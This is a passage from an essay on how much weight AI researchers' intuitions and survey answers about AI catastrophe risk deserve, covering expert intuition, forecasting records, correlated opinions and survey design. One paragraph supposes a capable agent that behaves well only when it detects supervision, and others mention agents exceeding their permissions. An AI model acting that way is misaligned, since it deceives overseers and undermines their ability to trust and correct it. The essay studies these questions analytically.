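The experimenters would need to record which step of the argument each reader rejects. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the claims in podcast debates about AI risk into definitions, facts, causes and morals, and the same method could work on readers' answers. The institute could also question its 22 participants again. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory, and the attack on Hugging Face is much closer to such a demonstration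 than anything they had seen in 2023. Sceptics who haven't changed their minds should be able to explain why the attack falls short of what they had in mind.

To separate an argument's merit from its persuasiveness, the experiment needs one more group, which would read an equally well-written argument with a flaw that both Carlsmith and Thorstad would recognise. If the flawed version convinced 35% of readers and the original 40%, being convinced would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, and outsiders could ignore the converts. If the flawed version convinced 10%, the ratio would be 4. With 210 readers for each of five versions, the experiment would need about 1,050 researchers. Grace's team recruited more than that in 2023. It offered $50 for a 16-minute survey, and at that rate payments would total roughly $50,000.

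## Whether AI researchers' gut judgments count as expert intuition

Halima took about three seconds to decide that people overstate the risks of AI. A fire commander can decide just as fast that a burning house is about to collapse, and his crew should get out without waiting for his reasons. If years of work on AI systems have taught Halima something she cannot easily put into words, her reaction could also be good evidence, even though she has not read the argument.

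In 2009 two psychologists set out when such reactions deserve trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein had spent much of his studying professionals who use it well, so they expected to disagree. Instead Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed on two conditions:

1. The environment has stable regularities, so a person can observe cues that go with what happens next.
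2. The person has practised for a long time and received quick, clear feedback.

The psychologist Herbert Simon treated intuition as recognition. A cue brings back something stored in memory, which supplies the answer. On this view, people can have skilled intuitions about a situation only if they have met enough similar ones and found out how they ended.

### From burning houses to world politics

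Klein found that fire commanders usually considered only one plan. They imagined carrying it out and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. This worked because they had seen many fires over more than a decade and had learned soon after each decision whether it was right.

Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Close questioning revealed the cues they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Halima might likewise know more than she can explain.

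Long-range political forecasting does not meet the first condition. In a study lasting about fifteen years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible. They point out that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and no amount of experience could help anyone predict that.

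People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. One early twentieth-century physician often correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid, because he felt their tongues with unwashed hands and infected them.

People cannot tell whether an intuition is skilled by how sure they feel. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he knew how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

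Kahneman and Klein call most professional expertise "fractionated", meaning that the same person has skill at some tasks and none at others. Auditors judge unpaid invoices well but may be much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise emerges only under particular conditions. An outsider therefore needs to know which tasks an AI researcher is an expert at.

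### Four tasks in one job

| Task | What shows a researcher that she was wrong | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging a training run | The model still fails to learn after her fix | Hours or days |
| Judging a new paper | The method fails when somebody tries it | Months, or never |
| Predicting next year's benchmark scores | The published score | About a year |
| Predicting how systems far more capable than today's will behave | Nothing so far | Unknown |

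Suppose a model's error shoots up during training. The researcher suspects the program is adjusting the model in steps that are too large, so she makes them smaller and restarts the run. By evening she knows whether she was right. The same faults recur, so after some years her hunches about broken runs deserve trust, much as the commander's do. But she learns nothing from a bug that makes a model slightly worse without anyone noticing.

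An AI researcher gets good feedback on papers whose methods she tries herself, but little on papers she rejects as a reviewer. A rejected paper attracts fewer readers, and she may take its obscurity as proof that she was right, even though her rejection may have helped cause it.

Benchmark scores give clear but infrequent feedback. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, collected 421 people's predictions of AI progress in 2025 so that they could check them when the year ended. Researchers who never write their predictions down can easily misremember them. Scores on leading benchmarks also often reach their ceiling within two years, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked.

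An outsider can recognise skill more quickly when there is more feedback. Suppose a skilled researcher is right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and an unskilled one is right 50% of the time. If a researcher diagnoses 50 broken runs in a few months and gets 35 right, the likelihood ratio in favour of skill is about 61. If she makes ten benchmark forecasts over two years and gets seven right, the ratio is only about 2.3. She has no results on the behaviour of far more capable systems, so the ratio there is 1.

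Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose heat shielding had unexpected damage. The firefighters had plenty of experience, but not with that kind of fire. Similarly, a researcher can have worked on AI for twenty years without dealing with a system that plans better than she does.

People who lack skill at a task may still have a strong intuition about it, because they unknowingly answer an easier question. Most people who are asked to guess the university grades of a student who read fluently at four choose grades as impressive as her early reading, though the two are only weakly related. A researcher asked whether future AI could disempower humanity may instead answer whether the systems in her laboratory could. Bengio's account of why he was calm fits this, since he recalls that his laboratory's systems seemed too incompetent to be threatening.

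### How researchers' forecasts have fared

The AI Impacts surveys provide the longest record of AI researchers' forecasts. The year by which researchers gave a 50% chance of machines that can do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. (Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey.) The expected wait fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 survey.

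If the forecasts were unbiased, each revision would be about equally likely to go either way, and three revisions would all move the date earlier by chance about one time in eight. The pattern therefore suggests that researchers underestimated progress, but the evidence is weak, partly because different people answered each time. Nobody can score these forecasts until machines can do every task.

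Their forecasts for particular tasks are more mixed. Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, and the expected date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11. But of the 18 tasks they had also asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in 2023 than in 2016. Moving a date later need not be a mistake. Someone who expects a bus within ten minutes should expect it later once six minutes have passed without one.

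However, some of the predicted dates had little to do with what AI could already do. Respondents in 2022 predicted that AI would write simple Python code around 2027, but chatbots could arguably do it in 2023. Alexander jokes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that nobody predicted the AI revolution except the 352 experts Grace surveyed in 2016. If the 2016 respondents did better on such tasks than the 2022 respondents, who had six more years of evidence, the field was not learning to forecast from experience.

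Researchers also seem to have misjudged which tasks would be hard. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem in mathematics, which put both mathematical tasks after 2043. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is confirmed, the forecast was more than fifteen years too late.

Answers also depended on the form of the question. Some respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and others gave the probability that machines would do so by certain years. In 2023, answers to the first form implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and answers to the second implied a 50% chance within 34. Adamczewski (2024) adds in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the published dates depend on how analysts fit curves to the answers and combine them.

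Kahneman and Klein consider inconsistency a major weakness of informal judgment. They describe 29 clinicians who diagnosed 861 patients from personality tests. A simple formula fitted to each clinician's own diagnoses was almost always more accurate than the clinician, because it treated similar cases consistently.

The Forecasting Research Institute now collects forecasts that it can check sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists. In one comparison, experts forecast a 2026 score of 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, when a system had already scored 33%. The AI specialists in the institute's earlier tournament had also underestimated AI's progress in competition mathematics.

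Some of the panel's questions don't allow such a check. For example, experts predicted that 23% of panel members would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario itself and corrected it after criticism, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*. In 2030 it can compare the forecast only with the panel's opinion, which may be wrong.

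Researchers who have underestimated AI progress have not necessarily underestimated its danger. A researcher who underestimated how well AI systems would score on tests could still be right that people will keep control of them. Faster progress might even reduce the danger, if more capable systems better understand what people want.

The errors weaken any reassurance based on long AI timelines, and they show that an AI researcher can be confidently wrong about AI. But in the institute's tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to views about long-term risk, so we can't tell from the record whether to raise or lower a researcher's estimate of the danger.

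### The best case for trusting them

Researchers have watched many systems do well in tests and fail when conditions changed, and they learned this from good feedback. That experience is a reason to doubt any story in which an AI takes over the world at its first attempt, because the AI would have to perform superbly in circumstances unlike its training.

But the same experience also supports the other side. If behaviour learned in training often breaks down in new conditions, a system's training to obey people might break down too. Catastrophe requires the system to stay competent in the new conditions while its good behaviour fails. Researchers who have seen many failures cannot tell from them how often that combination occurs unless they observed competence and good behaviour separately.

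Many researchers have also lived through the waves of hype that Krueger described, so they have reason to expect the next promised product to be late or worse than advertised. However, a long career includes only a few such waves. Most of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 had also seen progress speed up in their own areas, with 60% saying it had been faster in the second half of their time there and 17% saying it had been faster in the first.

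Machine-learning researchers' strongest claim to expert intuition concerns method. They constantly meet clever arguments that some technique should work, then test them by experiment. Suppose Halima has seen 40 such arguments tested and only four held up. By Laplace's rule of succession, the next one has about a 12% chance of holding up. When she hears a long, untested argument about AI catastrophe, her sense that such reasoning usually fails comes from real practice.

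The 40 arguments may be a poor reference class, though. Most were claims that a change would improve an already well-tuned system, and most changes to such a system make it worse. Predicting that an agent will avoid being switched off is a different kind of claim.

Kahneman and Klein say that recognising when a situation is unfamiliar is part of expertise. Weather forecasters and engineers typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence. A researcher with this skill would say that nobody can tell from AI catastrophe arguments what will happen, which is close to Oskar's position. Halima went further than her experience supports when she ticked "overstated".

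### Safety researchers face the same test

People who worry about AI have not seen far more capable systems either. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, Irving (2026), who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. If that title is right, nobody can have learned the answers from feedback, so there is no more reason to treat his 50% as skilled intuition than a sceptic's 0.1%.

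SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with Irving and eleven other current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. Irving's odds are 1 to 1 and Nanda's are at least 1 to 9, so the odds given by two people with similar experience differ by a factor of up to nine. Palisade acknowledges that its interviewees are unrepresentative, with safety team members over-represented.

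Sarma and colleagues observe more generally that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk. One would expect this if the available cues were weak, or if nobody had been able to learn what they mean.

Familiarity with the arguments may also make safety researchers too confident. According to Kahneman and Klein, people's confidence often depends on whether their information fits together, not on how good it is. Someone who has read twenty versions of Carlsmith's argument will find it more coherent than a newcomer does, but the extra versions add little evidence. A sceptic whose colleagues all give the same reasons not to worry can become overconfident in the same way.

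Safety researchers and other AI researchers are each expert in some tasks and not others. In Field's survey, the few safety researchers knew safety concepts better than the other respondents but knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Safety researchers also get quick feedback on some of their work. For example, they can test a prediction that a safeguard will withstand an attack by running the attack. This gives them good judgment about the safeguards of current systems, but that judgment doesn't extend to superhuman systems any more than Halima's debugging skill does.

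Replacing intuition with a formula would not settle the matter, because a formula needs many similar cases with known outcomes, and nobody has such a record for AI takeovers. Formulas have done well in other fields, where Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared them with human judges. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the humans did better in eight, and the rest showed no difference.

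Neither side's gut feelings about far more capable systems therefore deserve extra trust. Readers can check the premises of Carlsmith's written argument without trusting his intuition, but they cannot check the probabilities he assigns to them that way, because those are still largely matters of judgment.

### What watching agents can teach

During 2025 and 2026, many researchers set AI agents to work for hours at a time and saw what they did when a task proved difficult, rather than having to imagine it. A researcher can now predict whether an agent will stay within its permissions and check the logs the same day. If she does this hundreds of times, she will have practised under something like the conditions that Kahneman and Klein require for expert intuition. Her intuition about such agents could become as good as her intuition about training runs.

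The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that even OpenAI had much to learn about its own agents. But people learn less from one dramatic event than from many ordinary ones, and both sides can interpret the attack to fit what they already believed.

The feedback also has a serious gap because it comes from agents that people can still watch, stop and correct. If a more capable agent behaved well only when it detected supervision, months of reassuring results would make researchers more confident for a bad reason. Kahneman and Klein's physician was also misled despite plenty of practice and clear results. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing agents in conditions that the agents cannot tell from real use, though that becomes harder as agents improve.

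When leading researchers say what evidence would change their minds, they mostly name milestones that would show how fast AI is advancing but reveal little about whether people can control it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that 22 of the 25 people whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 discussed such evidence. Coding ability came up eight times, and one interviewee suggested 10,000 lines of code without an error. Others mentioned the length of task that AI can complete, or a tenfold rise in researchers' productivity. These answers are natural, since the interviews were about automating AI research.

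Two interviewees also said that companies might keep their best models to themselves. Then the few people inside those companies would get the most relevant feedback, and most academics would base their judgments on older systems.

AI Impacts collected its latest published answers in December 2024, so they cannot reflect what researchers have since learned from watching agents. A new survey could ask respondents how many hours they have spent supervising agents, then have them forecast outcomes such as how often the next model's agents will exceed their permissions. Within a year, outsiders could check whether the respondents with the most practice made the best forecasts, at least for agents that people can still supervise.

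## Four ways to count people who have not studied the question

Nobody has a track record of judging systems far more capable than today's, but journalists will keep reporting what share of AI researchers are worried. Whoever calculates that share has to decide how to count researchers who have never weighed the arguments, and this choice can change the result more than a real shift in opinion would.

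Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers. A hundred have engaged with an AI catastrophe argument, and 60 of them are concerned. The other 900 have not engaged. When a pollster asks, 270 of them say they are concerned and 630 say they are not. Four defensible rules turn these answers into four different headlines:

| Rule | Concerned | Unconcerned | No examined view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone | 33% | 67% | – |
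| Count only the engaged | 60% | 40% | – |
| Report abstentions | 6% | 4% | 90% |
| Discount shared heuristics | 44% | 56% | – |

The field is hypothetical, but its share of engaged researchers, 10%, is close to the share of AI Impacts' respondents who reported a particular interest in the subject.

Counting everyone is the right rule for some purposes. A conference organiser who wants to know whether members would vote for a resolution on AI risk should give Halima's three-second opinion the same weight as Ruth's, because their votes will count equally. The rule is harder to defend when somebody uses the 33% as evidence of how dangerous AI is.

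Reporting abstentions shows how few researchers have studied the argument. It puts 900 people in one column, and because most of them have some view, the column should be labelled "no examined view" rather than "no opinion". The small percentages are also easy to misuse. A campaigner could truthfully say that only 4% of researchers have studied the argument and remain unconcerned, and a sceptic could reply that only 6% have studied it and are concerned.

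### When 900 people are worth ten

The last rule in the table needs a measure of how much a group's members repeat one another. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that sources with related errors provide as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number is the group's effective number.

To calculate it, score each researcher 1 if she is concerned and 0 if she is not. If n researchers judge independently, the average of their scores has a variance of v/n, where v is the variance of a single score. If every pair of scores has the same positive correlation, the average is less steady, and its variance is v × (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) ÷ n. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) sets this equal to the variance for a group of independent judges and solves for the size of that group:

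effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

At a correlation of 0.1, the 900 unengaged researchers are worth 900 ÷ 90.9, or about 10 independent judgments, and the 100 engaged researchers are worth 100 ÷ 10.9, or about 9. Weighting each group's share of concerned members by its effective number gives

(9.9 × 30% + 9.2 × 60%) ÷ (9.9 + 9.2) ≈ 44%

However large a group is, its effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 10 here. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand-member committee that is equivalent to only about ten independent voters.

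The discount makes the rule hard to manipulate by recruitment. If a funder trained 1,000 more safety researchers, 60% of them concerned, the result from counting everyone would rise from 33% to 47%. With the discount, it would rise only from 44% to 45%.

The discount adds no weight for having engaged with the arguments. Each engaged researcher counts for about eight times as much as an unengaged one, but only because the engaged group is smaller and so has less repetition within it. If engaged researchers also think more independently, their weight increases. At a correlation of 0.01 among them, the 100 engaged researchers count as about 50 independent judgments, and the result is 55%.

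These correlations are assumed, not measured. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) points out that even people who decide separately tend to use similar information or process it similarly, so some correlation is likely. But people can also agree because they are good judges. Two independent people who are each right five times in six will agree 72% of the time. The relevant correlation is between people's mistakes, and measuring it requires questions with known answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which applies the same formula to panels of language-model judges, uses the correlation between the judges' errors. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophe, because nobody knows which researchers are wrong.

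Evidence from other subjects is only a rough guide. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed expert panels whose forecasts could later be checked against outcomes. He found that the accuracy of the experts' central estimates was modestly dependent, and that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

The result depends heavily on the assumed correlations:

| Correlation among the 900 | Correlation among the 100 | Effective numbers | Concerned |
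|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 900 and 100 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 and 50 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 and 9 | 44% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 and 9 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 10 and 3 | 37% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 45% |

Counting everyone therefore means assuming that no two researchers share a mistake. The 37% row is a realistic possibility, because people who study AI risk often read the same few books and train on the same programmes. A writer could get any answer between 30% and 60% by choosing suitable correlations, so anyone who uses this rule should publish several versions. The calculation also assumes that the two groups' errors are unrelated, although both read the same news.

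The effective number describes how steady an average is, but *The Phases of Hierarchy* shows that it does not by itself cap the accuracy of a majority vote. Imagine 1,000 people who are each right 60% of the time. On one question in ten they all copy the same person, and on the rest they judge independently. Any two people's answers then have a correlation of 0.1, so the effective number is about ten. But the majority is almost certain to be right when people judge independently, so it is right about 96% of the time overall. A majority of ten independent people would be right about 73% of the time.

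*Odds Law* describes a different pattern, in which a hidden common influence, such as shared training, shifts everyone's chance of being right. When it shifts that chance below half, adding people makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With the same 60% accuracy and the same correlation of 0.1, the majority of a very large crowd would be right only about 74% of the time. To know which pattern applies, a listener has to know how the researchers formed their opinions on this question.

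### Copied answers

The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2011), in *Consensus Gentium*, asks the same question about a much older argument, that God probably exists because most people believe so. Kelly thinks a widespread belief is good evidence only if its truth is part of the best explanation of why so many people hold it. If ten people work through a hard sum separately and all get 138, the best explanation is that 138 is correct. If nine of them copied from the tenth, the copying explains the agreement, and their ten answers are no better evidence than that one person's answer.

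So a listener should ask why 630 of the 900 are unconcerned. Perhaps AI is fairly safe and they have learned this from working with it daily, or perhaps they have all heard of the same failed prophecies. Kelly adds that a plausible rival explanation weakens the evidence even if no one has shown that it is correct. The listener can therefore discount the 630's numbers without proving that they share a rule of thumb. She should be just as suspicious of the 60 engaged researchers who are concerned, if most of them learned the argument from the same teachers.

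Kelly thinks less informed people should still count for something. If one person has watched ten draws from an urn of black and white marbles and another has watched six other draws, the first is better informed but should still revise his estimate after hearing the second's. If enough people who have each watched six draws report their estimates, those estimates together outweigh his.

In the invented field, this is the best case for counting everyone. Suppose each engaged researcher has seen ten draws, each unengaged researcher has seen six, and all the draws are separate. The unengaged researchers then have 5,400 of the 6,400 draws, and pooling them all gives 35%, almost the same as counting everyone. But if the 900 unengaged researchers all saw the same six draws and the 100 engaged researchers all saw the same ten, there are only sixteen draws, and pooling them gives 49%.

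Unengaged researchers have each watched different systems fail or misbehave, so their evidence is partly independent. But none of those systems was as capable as the ones the argument is about, and much of the evidence therefore concerns a different kind of system.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that a person whose opinion depends on someone else's can still add weight to it. Zach Barnett explains her argument in *Belief Dependence* using the example of an exam. A student who cannot solve a logic problem sees that Anna has written one answer and that Beth and Chad, who are about as good at logic, have written the opposite. He should favour Beth and Chad's answer, unless Chad copied it from Beth. Lackey replies that Chad's agreement is still further evidence if he checked Beth's reasoning, or considered whether she was reliable before trusting her. It adds nothing only if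 he would have copied any answer.

Suppose Beth is right five times in six. If Chad copies her blindly, their shared answer is 83% likely to be right. If he catches half of her mistakes and never spoils a correct answer, an answer they agree on is 91% likely to be right. If he works alone and is as reliable as Beth, the figure is 96%.

Halima's colleagues will include both kinds of copier. One asks her professor why he rejects the catastrophe argument, finds his reasons sensible and adopts his view. She hasn't engaged with the argument herself, but she has checked the reasons of someone who may have, so her opinion adds a little evidence. Another colleague picked up the same view from jokes over lunch, and that opinion adds almost no evidence.

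Barnett accepts Lackey's verdicts on these cases but rejects her conclusion that no principle of dependence can explain them. He tests for dependence by asking whether an outsider could have predicted the second opinion from the first. He imagines millions of people who tell the sex of a chicken from its strut, while one woman, Dawn, goes by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions say that a chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, an onlooker should be undecided, because the millions all apply one method and so count as one judgment. Opinions can therefore be dependent even when people reach them in isolation.

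Researchers do not apply rules of thumb so mechanically. If all 900 applied the same rule without error, they would all agree, yet 270 are concerned. But there could be two shared rules, with perhaps 630 people thinking of failed prophecies and 270 of alarming headlines. If the two rules were equally reliable, then by Barnett's reasoning there would be one judgment on each side, and an outsider would learn nothing from the 900.

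He also points out that the same person may copy others on one subject and think for herself on another, so an outsider has to judge the independence of each opinion separately. A researcher might form her own judgments about network design but borrow her view of catastrophe. Basing the discount on her independence on technical questions would then give that view too much weight.

Agreement between people with different blind spots can be stronger evidence than agreement between independent judges. Barnett gives the extreme case of two people who are each right five times in six but never make the same mistake, so whenever they agree they must be right. An engineer and a philosopher who both found the same premise of Carlsmith's argument false would come closer to this case than two engineers would.

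### Who takes up the subject

Counting only people who have studied the question would lead us to accept astrology, even though it seems like ordinary respect for expertise. Most people who have spent years casting horoscopes believe in them, because people who found astrology silly never took it up or soon gave it up. The forecaster Nuño Sempere has made this objection about AI risk. People who aren't persuaded by the arguments tend to leave early and work on something else, so those left to count are mostly people who were persuaded.

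In the invented field, selection alone could account for the difference between 30% and 60%. Of the 330 concerned researchers, 60 (18%) have engaged, compared with 40 (6%) of the 670 unconcerned. These numbers would arise if concerned researchers were three times as likely to study the subject, even if studying it never changed anyone's mind.

Early departures could have a similar effect. Suppose 160 researchers studied the argument and half found it persuasive. If a quarter of the persuaded and half of the unpersuaded then left, 60 concerned and 40 unconcerned researchers would remain, raising the concerned share from 50% to 60%.

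But people who leave AI risk research have still engaged with the argument. A pollster misses them only if she counts just those who currently work on AI risk, and she can include them by asking all researchers whether they have ever weighed the argument. Someone who stopped reading halfway is harder to classify. If he stopped because he thought a premise was false, he rejected the argument after weighing part of it, and he may understand it better than someone who read to the end and agreed without much thought.

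A pollster can also look for skilled critics. Thorstad engaged with the argument and rejected it, as did the sceptical forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute paid to study it. Payment kept people reading who might otherwise have stopped. But the institute recruited these forecasters because they were sceptics, so counting them would not show what share of researchers would stay sceptical after studying the argument.

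Critics like these can deserve more weight than their number alone would justify. By Barnett's test, an opinion carries more weight if an outsider could not have predicted it. A listener learns more from a safety researcher who concludes that the danger is small than from another who is worried, and more from a committed sceptic who becomes alarmed than from one who does not.

Those who dismiss the argument are self-selected too. People who expect AI to do great harm are less likely to choose a career building it, and some who become worried resign, as Coxon did. If 50 concerned people had stayed out of the invented field for this reason, counting them would raise the concerned share from 33% to 36%.

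Some doubters may also skip surveys. According to AI Impacts, a tiny informal poll suggested that about 10% of those who did not respond to its survey might have stayed away because of their opinions, though Grace thinks this unlikely. Even if that 10% all saw almost no danger, and the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents, the share of researchers giving extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance would fall only from about 47% to 43%.

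The cleanest way to separate the effect of studying from the effect of choosing to study is to pick 100 of the 900 at random and pay them to weigh the argument. Selection would be a poor explanation for the views of the existing 100 if about 60 of the new group ended up concerned, and a good one if about 30 did. Gates's interviews came closest to this, but an hour's conversation is shorter than a proper reading, and researchers could still decline.

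### What a survey should ask and publish

Organisers don't have to choose among the rules if they collect enough information for readers to apply any of them. A survey could do this with six additions:

1. **Engagement.** Ask whether respondents have ever read or heard the premises of an AI catastrophe argument, then ask them to pick out its steps from a list that includes false ones. This would catch people who think they know the argument but don't.
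2. **The step in dispute.** Ask those who reject the argument which premise they doubt. Someone who doubts that people will build such systems at all has a different objection from someone who expects to control them.
3. **A box for "no view".** Show it to a random half of respondents, so that the other half's answers remain comparable with earlier surveys.
4. **The source of the opinion.** Ask what respondents mainly relied on, such as their own experiments, colleagues, the news, or the record of past predictions. If most of the unconcerned name the same source, readers have a reason to assume a higher correlation.
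5. **The order of events.** Ask whether respondents were already worried before they studied the argument, and whether studying it changed their minds.
6. **Forecasts with answers.** Ask for a few predictions about the coming year. Once the results are known, analysts can measure how often people in each group made the same mistakes.

The sixth addition would provide the first measured correlations, but only for short-term questions. Researchers may copy one another more on catastrophe than on next year's test scores, so those correlations would be only a starting point.

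Field already recorded both familiarity with safety research and opinions about risk, but his sample was too small to divide into many groups. AI Impacts sends different questions to random fractions of its respondents, from 5% to 50%, so that it can ask more questions. When few respondents are engaged, very few of them may see a given question. If a tenth of its 2,778 respondents in 2023 were engaged, that would be about 280 people, and a question sent to a quarter of the sample would reach only about 70 of them. A result of 60% from that group could be about eleven points too high or too low by chance. The questions about engagement and the main question about catastrophe should therefore go to everyone.

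AI Impacts also tests its questions by asking people to think aloud while they answer. Organisers could use the same method to learn what respondents mean when they say they have weighed the argument. Some may have read Carlsmith's report, while others may only have seen a film about robots.

The published results should include a table that divides respondents by engagement and opinion, with both counts and percentages. Organisers should also report how many people they invited, how many refused and what reasons those people gave. Probabilities are more useful than a division into "concerned" and "unconcerned", because the answers vary widely. In a chart of 2022 survey results that Hanania cites, researchers' estimates of extinction risk range from 0.1% to 100%.

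Readers also need the individual answers, not only the organiser's average, so that they can choose how to combine them. Different methods can give very different results. If one researcher says 0.1% and another says 50%, the ordinary average is about 25%. Some forecasters prefer to multiply the odds and take the square root, which gives about 3%.

Publishing individual answers can make respondents identifiable, especially the few who have studied the argument. A colleague who knew the job titles of the few safety researchers Field surveyed, for example, might recognise their answers. Organisers can merge small categories before publication, or let outside analysts submit calculations and receive only the totals.
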